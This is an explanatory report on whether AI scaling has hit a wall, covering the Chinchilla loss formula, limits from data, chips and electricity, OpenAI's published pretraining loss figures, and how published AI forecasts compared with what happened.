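Developers kept enlarging base models because larger models predicted text better, and they could forecast the improvement with a simple formula. People who say that scaling has hit a wall may mean that this formula has stopped working, that developers are running out of text, chips or electricity, or that better prediction no longer makes models more useful.

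### The Chinchilla formula

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 language models. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and each learned from between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. The team fitted their final loss with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A/N^α is the extra error that comes from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error that comes from the limited amount of text it has seen. The exponents α and β set how fast these two terms shrink, and A and B set how large they are to begin with. E is what would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The reducible error is everything above E.

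The published constants were slightly wrong. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of dots in one of DeepMind's graphs and repeated the fit. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, obtained

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

DeepMind's program stopped searching for the best fit too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them. DeepMind also rounded the exponent β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The published margins of error were so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

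The table applies the corrected formula to two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, to show what its terms mean. The two models took similar amounts of computation to train, but Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on nearly five times as much text.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
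| Error from limited size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Error from limited text | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |

Chinchilla also performed better in practice. Developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on, and correcting the balance improved results about as much as doubling the computation would have.

### What it costs to halve the error

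In the cheapest mix of size and data, the two shrinking terms keep a fixed ratio, so halving the reducible error means halving both. With the published exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, that takes

- 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7 times as many parameters
- 2^(1/0.28), or about 11.9 times as many tokens

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so computation grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, here by a factor of about 91. With the corrected exponents, the factor is about 49.

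Renting the chips to retrain Chinchilla would cost very roughly $1 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. The table starts from that figure, with prices and methods held fixed.

| Computation, relative to Chinchilla | Reducible error | Predicted loss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.157 | 1.974 | $1 million |
| 49 | 0.078 | 1.896 | $49 million |
| 2,400 | 0.039 | 1.856 | $2.4 billion |
| 116,000 | 0.020 | 1.837 | $116 billion |

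The formula has no point at which improvement stops. But each halving costs about 49 times as much as the one before, so the limit for a developer who changes nothing else is money, as with supersonic airliners.

E looks more like a fundamental limit, since no model can predict the unpredictable part of a text. But researchers must estimate it by extending the curve far beyond any model they have trained. The correction alone raised the estimate of E from 1.69 to 1.82, a change about four fifths as large as Chinchilla's entire reducible error. A model that reached E would also predict text as well as anything can, so we can infer little from E about where ability would stop.

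The Chinchilla formula can fit past results closely and still be unreliable for much larger models. The usual fitting procedure starts from 4,500 combinations of constants and keeps the best result, but quite different combinations can fit almost equally well, which *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) calls the Rashomon effect. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which the effects of model size and data interact. On one large set of training runs, both formulas accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in loss, but for models larger than those used in the fit, the Chinchilla formula's error was three times that of the *Skaling* formula.

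The constants also describe only one way of training. Better algorithms or cleaner text lower the curve, and in a 2024 study Epoch AI estimated that such improvements had halved the computation needed for a given loss about every eight months. At that rate, better algorithms alone would reduce the computation needed 49-fold in a little under four years.

### Why loss is a poor guide to ability

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with whether an answer is right. Suppose one token in a thousand is the decisive step of a calculation, and a new model raises its probability from 1 to 90 percent. The average loss falls by only 0.0045, which would hardly show on a graph, although the model goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding. Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers, describes a similar view within the OpenAI team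 that built GPT-4.5, that small improvements in loss can bring much larger changes in behaviour.

Ability can also improve with no change in loss. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss (the loss after the first stage of training on text), but GPT-4o scored 127 on a general index of capabilities and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of answer more likely.

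Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much of recent progress is not reflected in pretraining loss. It compares reasoning models with public parameters whose base models had equal loss. Newer models still scored higher, and their scores rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open models overall (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code or on web pages. So if pretraining loss had stopped improving, progress in these models might have slowed by about half. Ivanov doubts that the figure carries over reliably to the leading companies' private models.

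### The data wall

The data term in the formula shrinks only if developers can find more text. In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI forecast that developers would probably use up high-quality text, such as books, news and scientific papers, before 2026. They expected lower-quality text to run out between 2030 and 2050. The forecast became known as the data wall.

Epoch AI revised its forecast of when developers would run out of public text in June 2024. It now estimated that people had written the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. The date changed because carefully filtered web pages had turned out to work about as well for training as the books and papers that Epoch AI had counted as high quality, and because developers could train a model on the same text several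 times and it would keep learning.

In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured how much language models gain from training on the same text repeatedly. Up to about four passes were nearly as good as new text, but the benefit of further passes fell towards zero, so repetition can only postpone the data shortage.

Developers have also found and made more text. The Chinese company Alibaba trained Qwen3, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, twice as many as it used for the previous version. It used one model to extract text from scanned documents and others to write textbooks, questions and code. Anthropic bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

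In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output gradually lose the rarer patterns in the original data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that this largely stops if developers add model-written text to the human text instead of replacing it. A model's output is most useful for training when something else can check it. If a model writes 100 attempted proofs and a proof checker accepts three, those three are dependable training material that no person had to write.

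The data wall is also further away than the predicted dates suggest, because those dates assumed that training runs would keep growing quickly. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^26 operations needs about 18 trillion tokens, or 6 percent of Epoch AI's estimated stock of 300 trillion. Using the whole stock once would take about 3 × 10^28 operations. Companies often train smaller models on far more text than this ratio implies, because small models are cheaper to run, and this uses up the supply sooner.

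Base models have kept improving since the 2022 date passed, so high-quality text was not the barrier many readers thought it was. But Epoch AI never said progress would stop when the text ran out, and it is too early to check its 2028 estimate.

### Chips and electricity

In August 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a training run each kind of shortage would allow by 2030. The right-hand column compares Epoch's central estimates with a run of 10^26 operations, about five times the estimated size of GPT-4's training run.

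| Shortage | Largest run possible by 2030 (operations) | Relative to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10^29 | 2,000 times |
| Chips | 9 × 10^29 | 9,000 times |
| Data, including images and video | 2 × 10^30 | 20,000 times |
| Delays in moving data between chips | 10^31 | 100,000 times |

All four figures are uncertain by a factor of ten or more, and they hold only if somebody spends hundreds of billions of dollars. Electricity is the first limit because power stations and transmission lines take years to build. For chips, Epoch AI expected the main bottlenecks to be fast memory and the equipment that joins it to the processor.

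Even the lowest of these ceilings leaves a lot of room for better models. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, 2,000 times as much computation would cut the reducible error by about three quarters, even if methods did not improve.

A year later, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute estimated that the largest training runs would draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts by 2030. One gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, can power roughly 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, including cooling. At 40 percent of their top speed, those chips would complete 10^26 operations in about four days. The amount of power available therefore does not limit pretraining runs of that size, although companies also need power to serve users, run experiments and do reinforcement learning.

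Higher prices and voter opposition are already making expansion harder. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), found that investment in data centres had climbed sharply and that the prices of direct inputs such as memory chips had also risen. American voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026, according to the *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026). Local opposition can delay a data centre or lead developers to build it elsewhere at a higher cost.

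### The slowdown of 2024

Marcus said in March 2022, a year before GPT-4 came out, that deep learning was hitting a wall. The claim gained support from inside the industry in November 2024, when The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Marcus took the reports as confirmation, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "there is no wall".

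Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had done as much as anyone to promote scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. At a conference in December he compared data to a fossil fuel, because there is only one internet, and said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He did not predict an end to progress, and in the same talk he named synthetic data and longer reasoning as possible ways forward. He had left OpenAI to start a company that was looking for another method.

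OpenAI released the large model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It charged 30 times as much for input as it did for GPT-4o and withdrew the model from its service for developers that July. OpenAI's launch figures compare it with o3-mini, a much cheaper model trained to reason:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9% | 37% | 87% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 54% | 71% | 80% |
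| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 31% | 38% | 61% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38% | 63% | 15% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, so the extra pretraining had improved the model. The gains were largest on factual questions, because a model has to store facts in its parameters. But a small reasoning model did far better on mathematics and software for much less money, and few customers had a reason to pay for GPT-4.5.

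In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported an experiment that isolated the effect of reinforcement learning. It took a finished base model and, with no further pretraining, trained it only on problems with checkable answers. The model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam rose from 16 to 71 percent. DeepSeek later put the cost of this stage at about $200,000, compared with $5.6 million in chip time for training the base model. At those prices it made sense for companies to spend their next dollar on reinforcement learning, whether or not pretraining had reached a limit.

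Epoch AI found that AI capabilities began improving faster around the time reasoning models arrived, according to three of its four measures. The fourth, based on a set of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In those tasks, a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning had not focused on conditions like these, so the gains may have been narrower than they appear on the general indexes.

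Spending on reinforcement learning can't keep growing at its early pace. Josh You of Epoch AI pointed out in May 2025 that companies were increasing it about tenfold every few months, which was possible only because they had started from so little. Once reinforcement learning used as much computation as pretraining, it could grow only as fast as the companies' total supply of chips.

### OpenAI's loss record

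Until late 2026 outsiders could only guess whether pretraining had stalled, because the leading companies kept their loss figures secret. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist published his company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes that companies use loss as a shared measure of progress and agree not to pass certain levels until safety work has caught up. The figures measure how well OpenAI's base models predict a private sample of the company's own code. The table lists the main ones, taken from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and its last column converts each into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token.

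| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% |

The record supports both sides of the 2024 argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Apart from GPT-4.5, which was larger and had a lower loss, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. Near the end of the period, GPT-5 Pro scored 150 on Epoch AI's capability index in October 2025, and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155 that December. Pretraining loss began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3 in early 2026.

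*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, a fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken about seven years.

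Under ordinary scaling, loss should fall more and more slowly if computation grows at a steady rate, because each doubling of computation removes the same fraction of a shrinking remainder. A sudden acceleration means that OpenAI greatly increased its computation, found better methods, or changed something that affects the measurement.

Several details make the measurement hard to interpret:

- The sample is small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact.
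- The sample is all code, so a training mix with more code would lower the loss without making the model better at anything else. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions the share of code as one of the dull but useful things that pretraining teams adjust.
- GPT-4o came with a new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. If a tokenizer produces 10 percent fewer tokens from the same text, the loss per token rises by 11 percent even if the model predicts the whole text equally well. OpenAI may not have corrected for this, in which case the flat years hide some real progress.

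OpenAI plotted loss against dates. Raschka, who argued in 2025 that pretraining was "boring" and had not reached a plateau, would also like to see it plotted against computation. Without knowing how much computation each model used, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether returns from scale have improved or the company used more computation.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation. It argues that OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems in about March 2026, which let it apply two years of accumulated research at once on a supply of chips that had kept growing. If so, the steep fall comes from OpenAI catching up, and it should slow down again. The explanation also fits a statement from Google in November 2025, when Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of its Gemini project, credited better pretraining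 for much of Gemini 3's improvement and saw "no walls in sight".

The fall in loss has not produced a similar break in the trend of ability. Two general indexes of AI capability stayed close to their earlier trends in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that gains a lot from writing a long chain of thought can keep up on such an index despite having a weaker base model. The years of flat loss before 2026 therefore did not mark a ceiling on ability, and the steep fall did not mean that progress in ability had sped up sevenfold.

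Whether the critics of 2024 were wrong depends on which claim they made. Sutskever's description of a plateau was accurate for most of OpenAI's models at the time. OpenAI's newer base models have overturned the stronger claim, that pretraining could not get much further, by reaching a loss well below GPT-4.5's. The inference that language models would therefore stop improving had already failed, because developers used reinforcement learning to improve them while pretraining was still flat. Sutskever also said that pretraining "as we know it" will end, but he gave no date or level of performance, so that prediction remains open.

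### Better algorithms or more computation

Anthropic responded with its own figures on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, published a loss curve for its models, and it also falls over time. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he saw drawbacks in using it to set limits, partly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica notes Anthropic's further concern that a cap on loss would give companies a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, which has alignment problems of its own.

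Loss has fallen at both companies, but the third report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), published on 10 November, argued that scaling was reaching its limits. AI100 is a Stanford University project in which an expert panel assesses the field every five years. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford led the 12 panellists, who included Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker. According to Constantin's summary, they concluded that scaling had driven the main advances since 2021, but that new, high-quality data was running short and computation for the leading models had become too expensive. They expected the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

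How much these shortages matter depends on how far better algorithms can make up for them. If algorithms keep improving at the pace Epoch AI estimated in 2024, a shortage of data or money for larger training runs would slow progress less than the word "limits" implies. The panel's forecast of a next phase describes much of what had already happened since late 2024. The panel warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it, and OpenAI published its loss figures twelve days later.

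But finding better algorithms also takes computation, because researchers train many experimental models, most of which are never released. A company could therefore keep its final training runs small and still need far more chips every year. If so, cost would limit the search for better methods as well as the size of the models.

The panel has good evidence for its view that "AI is not yet paying its way". It pointed out that the returns don't show up in economic statistics or in companies' results. Carollo and colleagues also found that AI's effect on American productivity had been small up to mid-2026, though the companies making the models had grown extremely fast. Investors are paying for data centres because they expect much larger returns later. If they lost patience, the growth of computation could stop far below the levels at which Epoch AI expects electricity or chips to run short.

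## Dated forecasts and surveys scored against results

Researchers, professional forecasters and critics have published forecasts of AI progress with a date or a number attached, and many can now be compared with what happened. Most of these forecasts were too low in 2025 and 2026, while the best-known ones from earlier decades were far too high. Nearly all the errors were about how fast AI would improve.

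### Forecasts of test scores and revenue

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, reviewed his own forecasts in October 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with what several groups had expected. He concluded that superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

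Many of his figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of 339 experts, with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Each participant gives a median forecast, the figure they think the result is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. The table shows the median of the experts' forecasts.

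| Question | Median expert forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 31% | about 41% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2027 | 55% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, 2026 | 14% | at least 33% soon after the survey |
| METR 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

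FrontierMath is a set of hundreds of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The score at the end of 2025 beat the median forecast but was just within the 23 to 41 percent range that the typical expert gave even odds of containing it. The September 2026 score was a much bigger surprise, because the typical expert had given only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 93 percent by the end of 2030.

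In June 2026, the test's developers corrected errors in 42 percent of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. If some of those errors were in the official answers, models had been losing marks for correct solutions, and the corrections may explain part of the rise in the later score.

Todd seems to have overstated his error. He reports forecasting 32 percent for the end of 2026, but LEAP asked about January 1 of 2026, 2028 and 2031. If his forecast was for January 1, 2026, it was about 9 percentage points too low, not 62.

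The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming, soon after the survey closed in December 2025. The median expert had expected that score at the end of 2030. Todd gives 53 percent as the best score at the end of 2025. But a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 12 to 62 percent. The forecast was too low, but the sample is too small to show by how much.

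METR's time horizon is the length of software task at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. Todd writes that most people expected the horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026 and that a model reached it in April. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3 hours for the public, 3.4 for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, and dates the result of 3 hours 6 minutes to 8 May. That result beat only the public's forecast, but the other two still had nearly eight months to run.

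Forecasts of AI revenue and use were also too low. Superforecasters expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that it reached $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7 percent.

### Whether almost everyone was too slow

Other forecasts for 2025 fit Todd's headline less well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath, 40 percent, was almost exactly right. The survey's forecast for a test of simple computer tasks was 60 percent, and the result was 72.6 percent. Its only large error was on a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 points too low. On Metaculus's question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st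 2025?* (2024), the median from 15 forecasters was 65.7 percent, about 25 points too high.

The starting figure may account for some of the difference, because people asked for a number tend to stay close to one they have just seen. LEAP's experts were told that the best FrontierMath score was 19 percent, while the survey that Epoch AI examined used 24 percent, the figure after OpenAI's o3.

Todd's ranking of the groups is also shaky. Murphy and colleagues found that superforecasters and experts gave similar answers on FrontierMath. On METR's test, superforecasters expected slightly faster progress, with a model managing eight-hour tasks by 2028, while experts said 2030. Older evidence fits Todd's ranking better. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent;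 AI reached that standard in July 2025.

These errors are also not independent. Mathematics, programming and revenue all improved partly because developers trained models to reason, so a single surprise about reasoning could have made every forecast wrong.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of score gains in percentage points. On a hard test, a rise from 2 to 4 percent can take as much progress as a later rise from 10 to 20 percent, because both are doublings. Someone who saw the first rise and expected another two points would have forecast much too low a score.

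### What surveys of researchers asked

The largest errors were about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences predicted when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054. He dates the first AI solution to September 2026, and the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, followed in November.

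In 2025, LEAP experts forecast an easier milestone, that AI would solve or "substantially assist" in solving a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert gave a 10 percent chance by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. Linear interpolation between the last two figures gives a 50 percent chance by about 2037, 17 years before the other survey's median. The experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the chance by 2040 above 81 percent, and another quarter put it below 30 percent.

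Todd himself had given a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. Events with a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten, so a single one doesn't prove that LEAP's experts were badly calibrated. A median 28 years too late is harder to excuse, though some of those researchers must have given much earlier dates.

Results from such surveys also depend on how the questions are worded and how the answers are analysed. The December 2024 survey belongs to a series that began in 2016. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains how analysts derive a date from the answers in this series. Each researcher gives several pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a curve to each researcher's pairs and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement.

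Wording can matter even more. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. They gave the same odds for the automation of every occupation, which sounds similar, by 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects, anchoring and the choice of participants among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. It also notes that the forecast dates have moved steadily earlier with each survey.

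The original paper on the LEAP survey misreported a widely cited result, stating that the average expert saw a 28 percent chance of AI progress levelling off near current abilities by 2030. The question had asked what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios in 2030, not how likely each scenario was. An expert could be certain that progress would be moderate and still expect 28 percent of colleagues to choose "slow". *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* recounts how critics pointed this out and the institute revised its report. The post also argues that even the "slow" scenario involved a great deal of progress, so a vote for it would not have been a vote for a plateau.

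LEAP's 2026 question about AGI gives a better idea of whether experts expect a permanent limit. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms all but the top tenth of professionals on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do agree by then, the median date was 2050. Without that assumption, the chance reaches 50 percent in roughly 2057. The 20 percent chance that it doesn't happen this century covers slow progress as well as impossibility.

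In a survey for a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76 percent of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Most respondents worked in universities.

That claim is still open. By early 2025, "current approaches" already included models trained to reason with reinforcement learning. The majority will have been wrong if much larger versions of those models reach AGI, and right if AGI needs a new ingredient. People may disagree about which ingredients count as new, so the claim could stay open even after AGI arrives. Respondents also said "unlikely" rather than "impossible", so reaching AGI by scaling would show that they judged the odds poorly, but it would not refute a claim of impossibility.

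### Ed Zitron's predictions

Ed Zitron, a technology writer, is among the most widely cited AI sceptics. The programmer Dan Luu checked his record in 2026 in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* Luu works through one case in detail, a talk from November 2024 in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Zitron also argued that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow and were pushing AI into their products out of desperation.

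| Company | Revenue in 2024 | Revenue in 2025 | Growth in first half of 2026, from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $165 billion | $201 billion | 30% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $350 billion | $403 billion | 23% |
| Microsoft | $262 billion | $305 billion | 18% |

Profits also rose at all three. Luu concedes that Meta could still be slowly failing, but he objects to Zitron's reasoning as much as to his conclusion. Zitron relied on an outside company's estimate that Facebook was losing users, although Meta's own figures showed no lasting decline. He also blamed one executive for damaging Google's search engine. Luu, who used to work at Google, agrees that its search has serious problems, but points out that YouTube and cloud computing could have kept the company growing.

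In 2022 Luu examined the predictions of well-known futurists, including optimists such as Ray Kurzweil, and found that they were generally wrong too. He thinks people who call something impossible while it is already happening are probably mistaken.

Zitron's prediction about dying companies is financial, and it has failed so far. We can't judge from that whether he was right about the technology, and technical success doesn't guarantee profits, as Concorde's owners found. In his best-known technical claim, from March 2024, he suggested that generative AI might already have peaked. He didn't specify a measure of ability, but later models have far outperformed those of early 2024 on any of the usual tests.

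### Gary Marcus's predictions

Marcus has made more checkable predictions, and several have held up. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he looks back at warnings he began giving in August 2023. He had expected OpenAI to lose its lead because every company was using similar methods and data. He also expected that, without a lasting technical advantage, companies would have to cut prices and would struggle to make a profit.

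OpenAI has lost its clear lead. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's best model second, behind Anthropic's. Profits have also been scarce. The Next Web reported that OpenAI made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Marcus admits that he was wrong about how long investors' enthusiasm would last.

Marcus's worst forecast was about mathematics. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw AI's rapid progress in the subject. Todd recalls that Marcus dismissed Schmidt's forecast as "pure fantasy".

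| Prediction | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI will not keep its lead (2023) | Right |
| AI companies will struggle to make profits (2023) | Mostly right |
| High valuations will not last (2023) | Too early, by his own account |
| Schmidt's forecast for mathematics is fantasy | Wrong |
| Image models will still fail easily on complex scenes at the end of 2027 | Not yet due |
| AGI will not arrive in 2027 | Not yet due |

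Marcus may have been early again in November 2026. On 13 November, after a fall in technology shares, he wrote that the bubble seemed to be bursting and that Anthropic's planned stock-market listing could be at risk. Anthropic listed its shares six days later, and the Associated Press reported that the company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. According to Fortune, the shares fell below their offer price within a week but were about 45 percent above it by 4 December. That was only three weeks after Marcus's post, which is too soon to tell whether he was early.

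Two clear successes out of four specific predictions is a respectable record, but the sample is tiny, Marcus picked the successes himself, and both are about business. His 2022 claim that deep learning was hitting a wall is too vague to score the same way.

### Forecasts that expected too much

AI researchers of the 1960s and 1970s made the opposite error, predicting progress far too early. In November 1970, Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, who co-wrote *Perceptrons*, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him, so the quotation is poor evidence of what he believed.

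There is better evidence that leading researchers were far too optimistic. Minsky wrote in a 1967 book that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, but in 1985 they still could not.

Forecasts for self-driving cars failed more recently. In 2016 Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he expected more than a million robotaxis on the road within about a year. Tesla did not carry paying passengers in self-driving cars until June 2025, with an employee on board to supervise. Ford announced in 2016 that it would put a car with no steering wheel or pedals into a ride service in 2021, but it never launched the car.

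LEAP's experts may be repeating this mistake, even though they were too cautious about mathematics. They expected driverless cars to provide 7 percent of American ride-hailing trips in 2027. Murphy and colleagues estimated the total at 13.6 million trips a day in 2024, so 7 percent would be about 6.7 million trips a week. Waymo, the largest operator, was providing a little over half a million a week in November 2026, according to Fortune, or about 0.5 percent of the 2024 total. It would have to grow roughly thirteenfold to reach 7 percent by itself. The superforecasters' forecast of 2 percent looks more realistic, though it would still require a fourfold rise.

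A car company needs permits, vehicles and maintenance depots, and has to expand cautiously from city to city, while a better language model can reach every customer on the day of its release. Forecasters who apply the pace of one field to the other can therefore overestimate how fast a car service will spread or underestimate how fast a language model will.

Overconfident forecasts about language models are easy to find as well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026, and only the one about the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The four failures were

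- Geoffrey Hinton's forecast in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years
- a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in 2025
- Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

Because the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, the one-in-five success rate doesn't apply to forecasts in general. Some failed predictions were also close. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a forecast that gave a 60 percent chance of one of OpenAI's reasoning models solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. That forecast was wrong, but by much less than those of the researchers who expected to wait until the 2050s.

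The best-known detailed scenario is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It describes AI automating its own research and rapidly surpassing people. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that real progress was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, and the group later raised this to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, a year of events in the scenario takes about 18 months.

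The grade for METR's time horizon depends on which forecast it is measured against. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as the group's own model had implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as the graph published with the scenario, which contained an error and showed a steeper curve. The scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

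### Test results and work inside the companies

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the forecasts that did well on benchmarks are badly wrong about real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compared estimated time horizons with new figures from OpenAI and Google on how well AI handles their employees' research tasks.

For the newest models, people often estimate METR's time horizon from a model's score on Epoch AI's general capability index. By this method, the best model on 1 September 2026 could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80 percent success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure inside OpenAI, which implies about 12 minutes, and 177 times the figure inside Google, which implies about 9 minutes.

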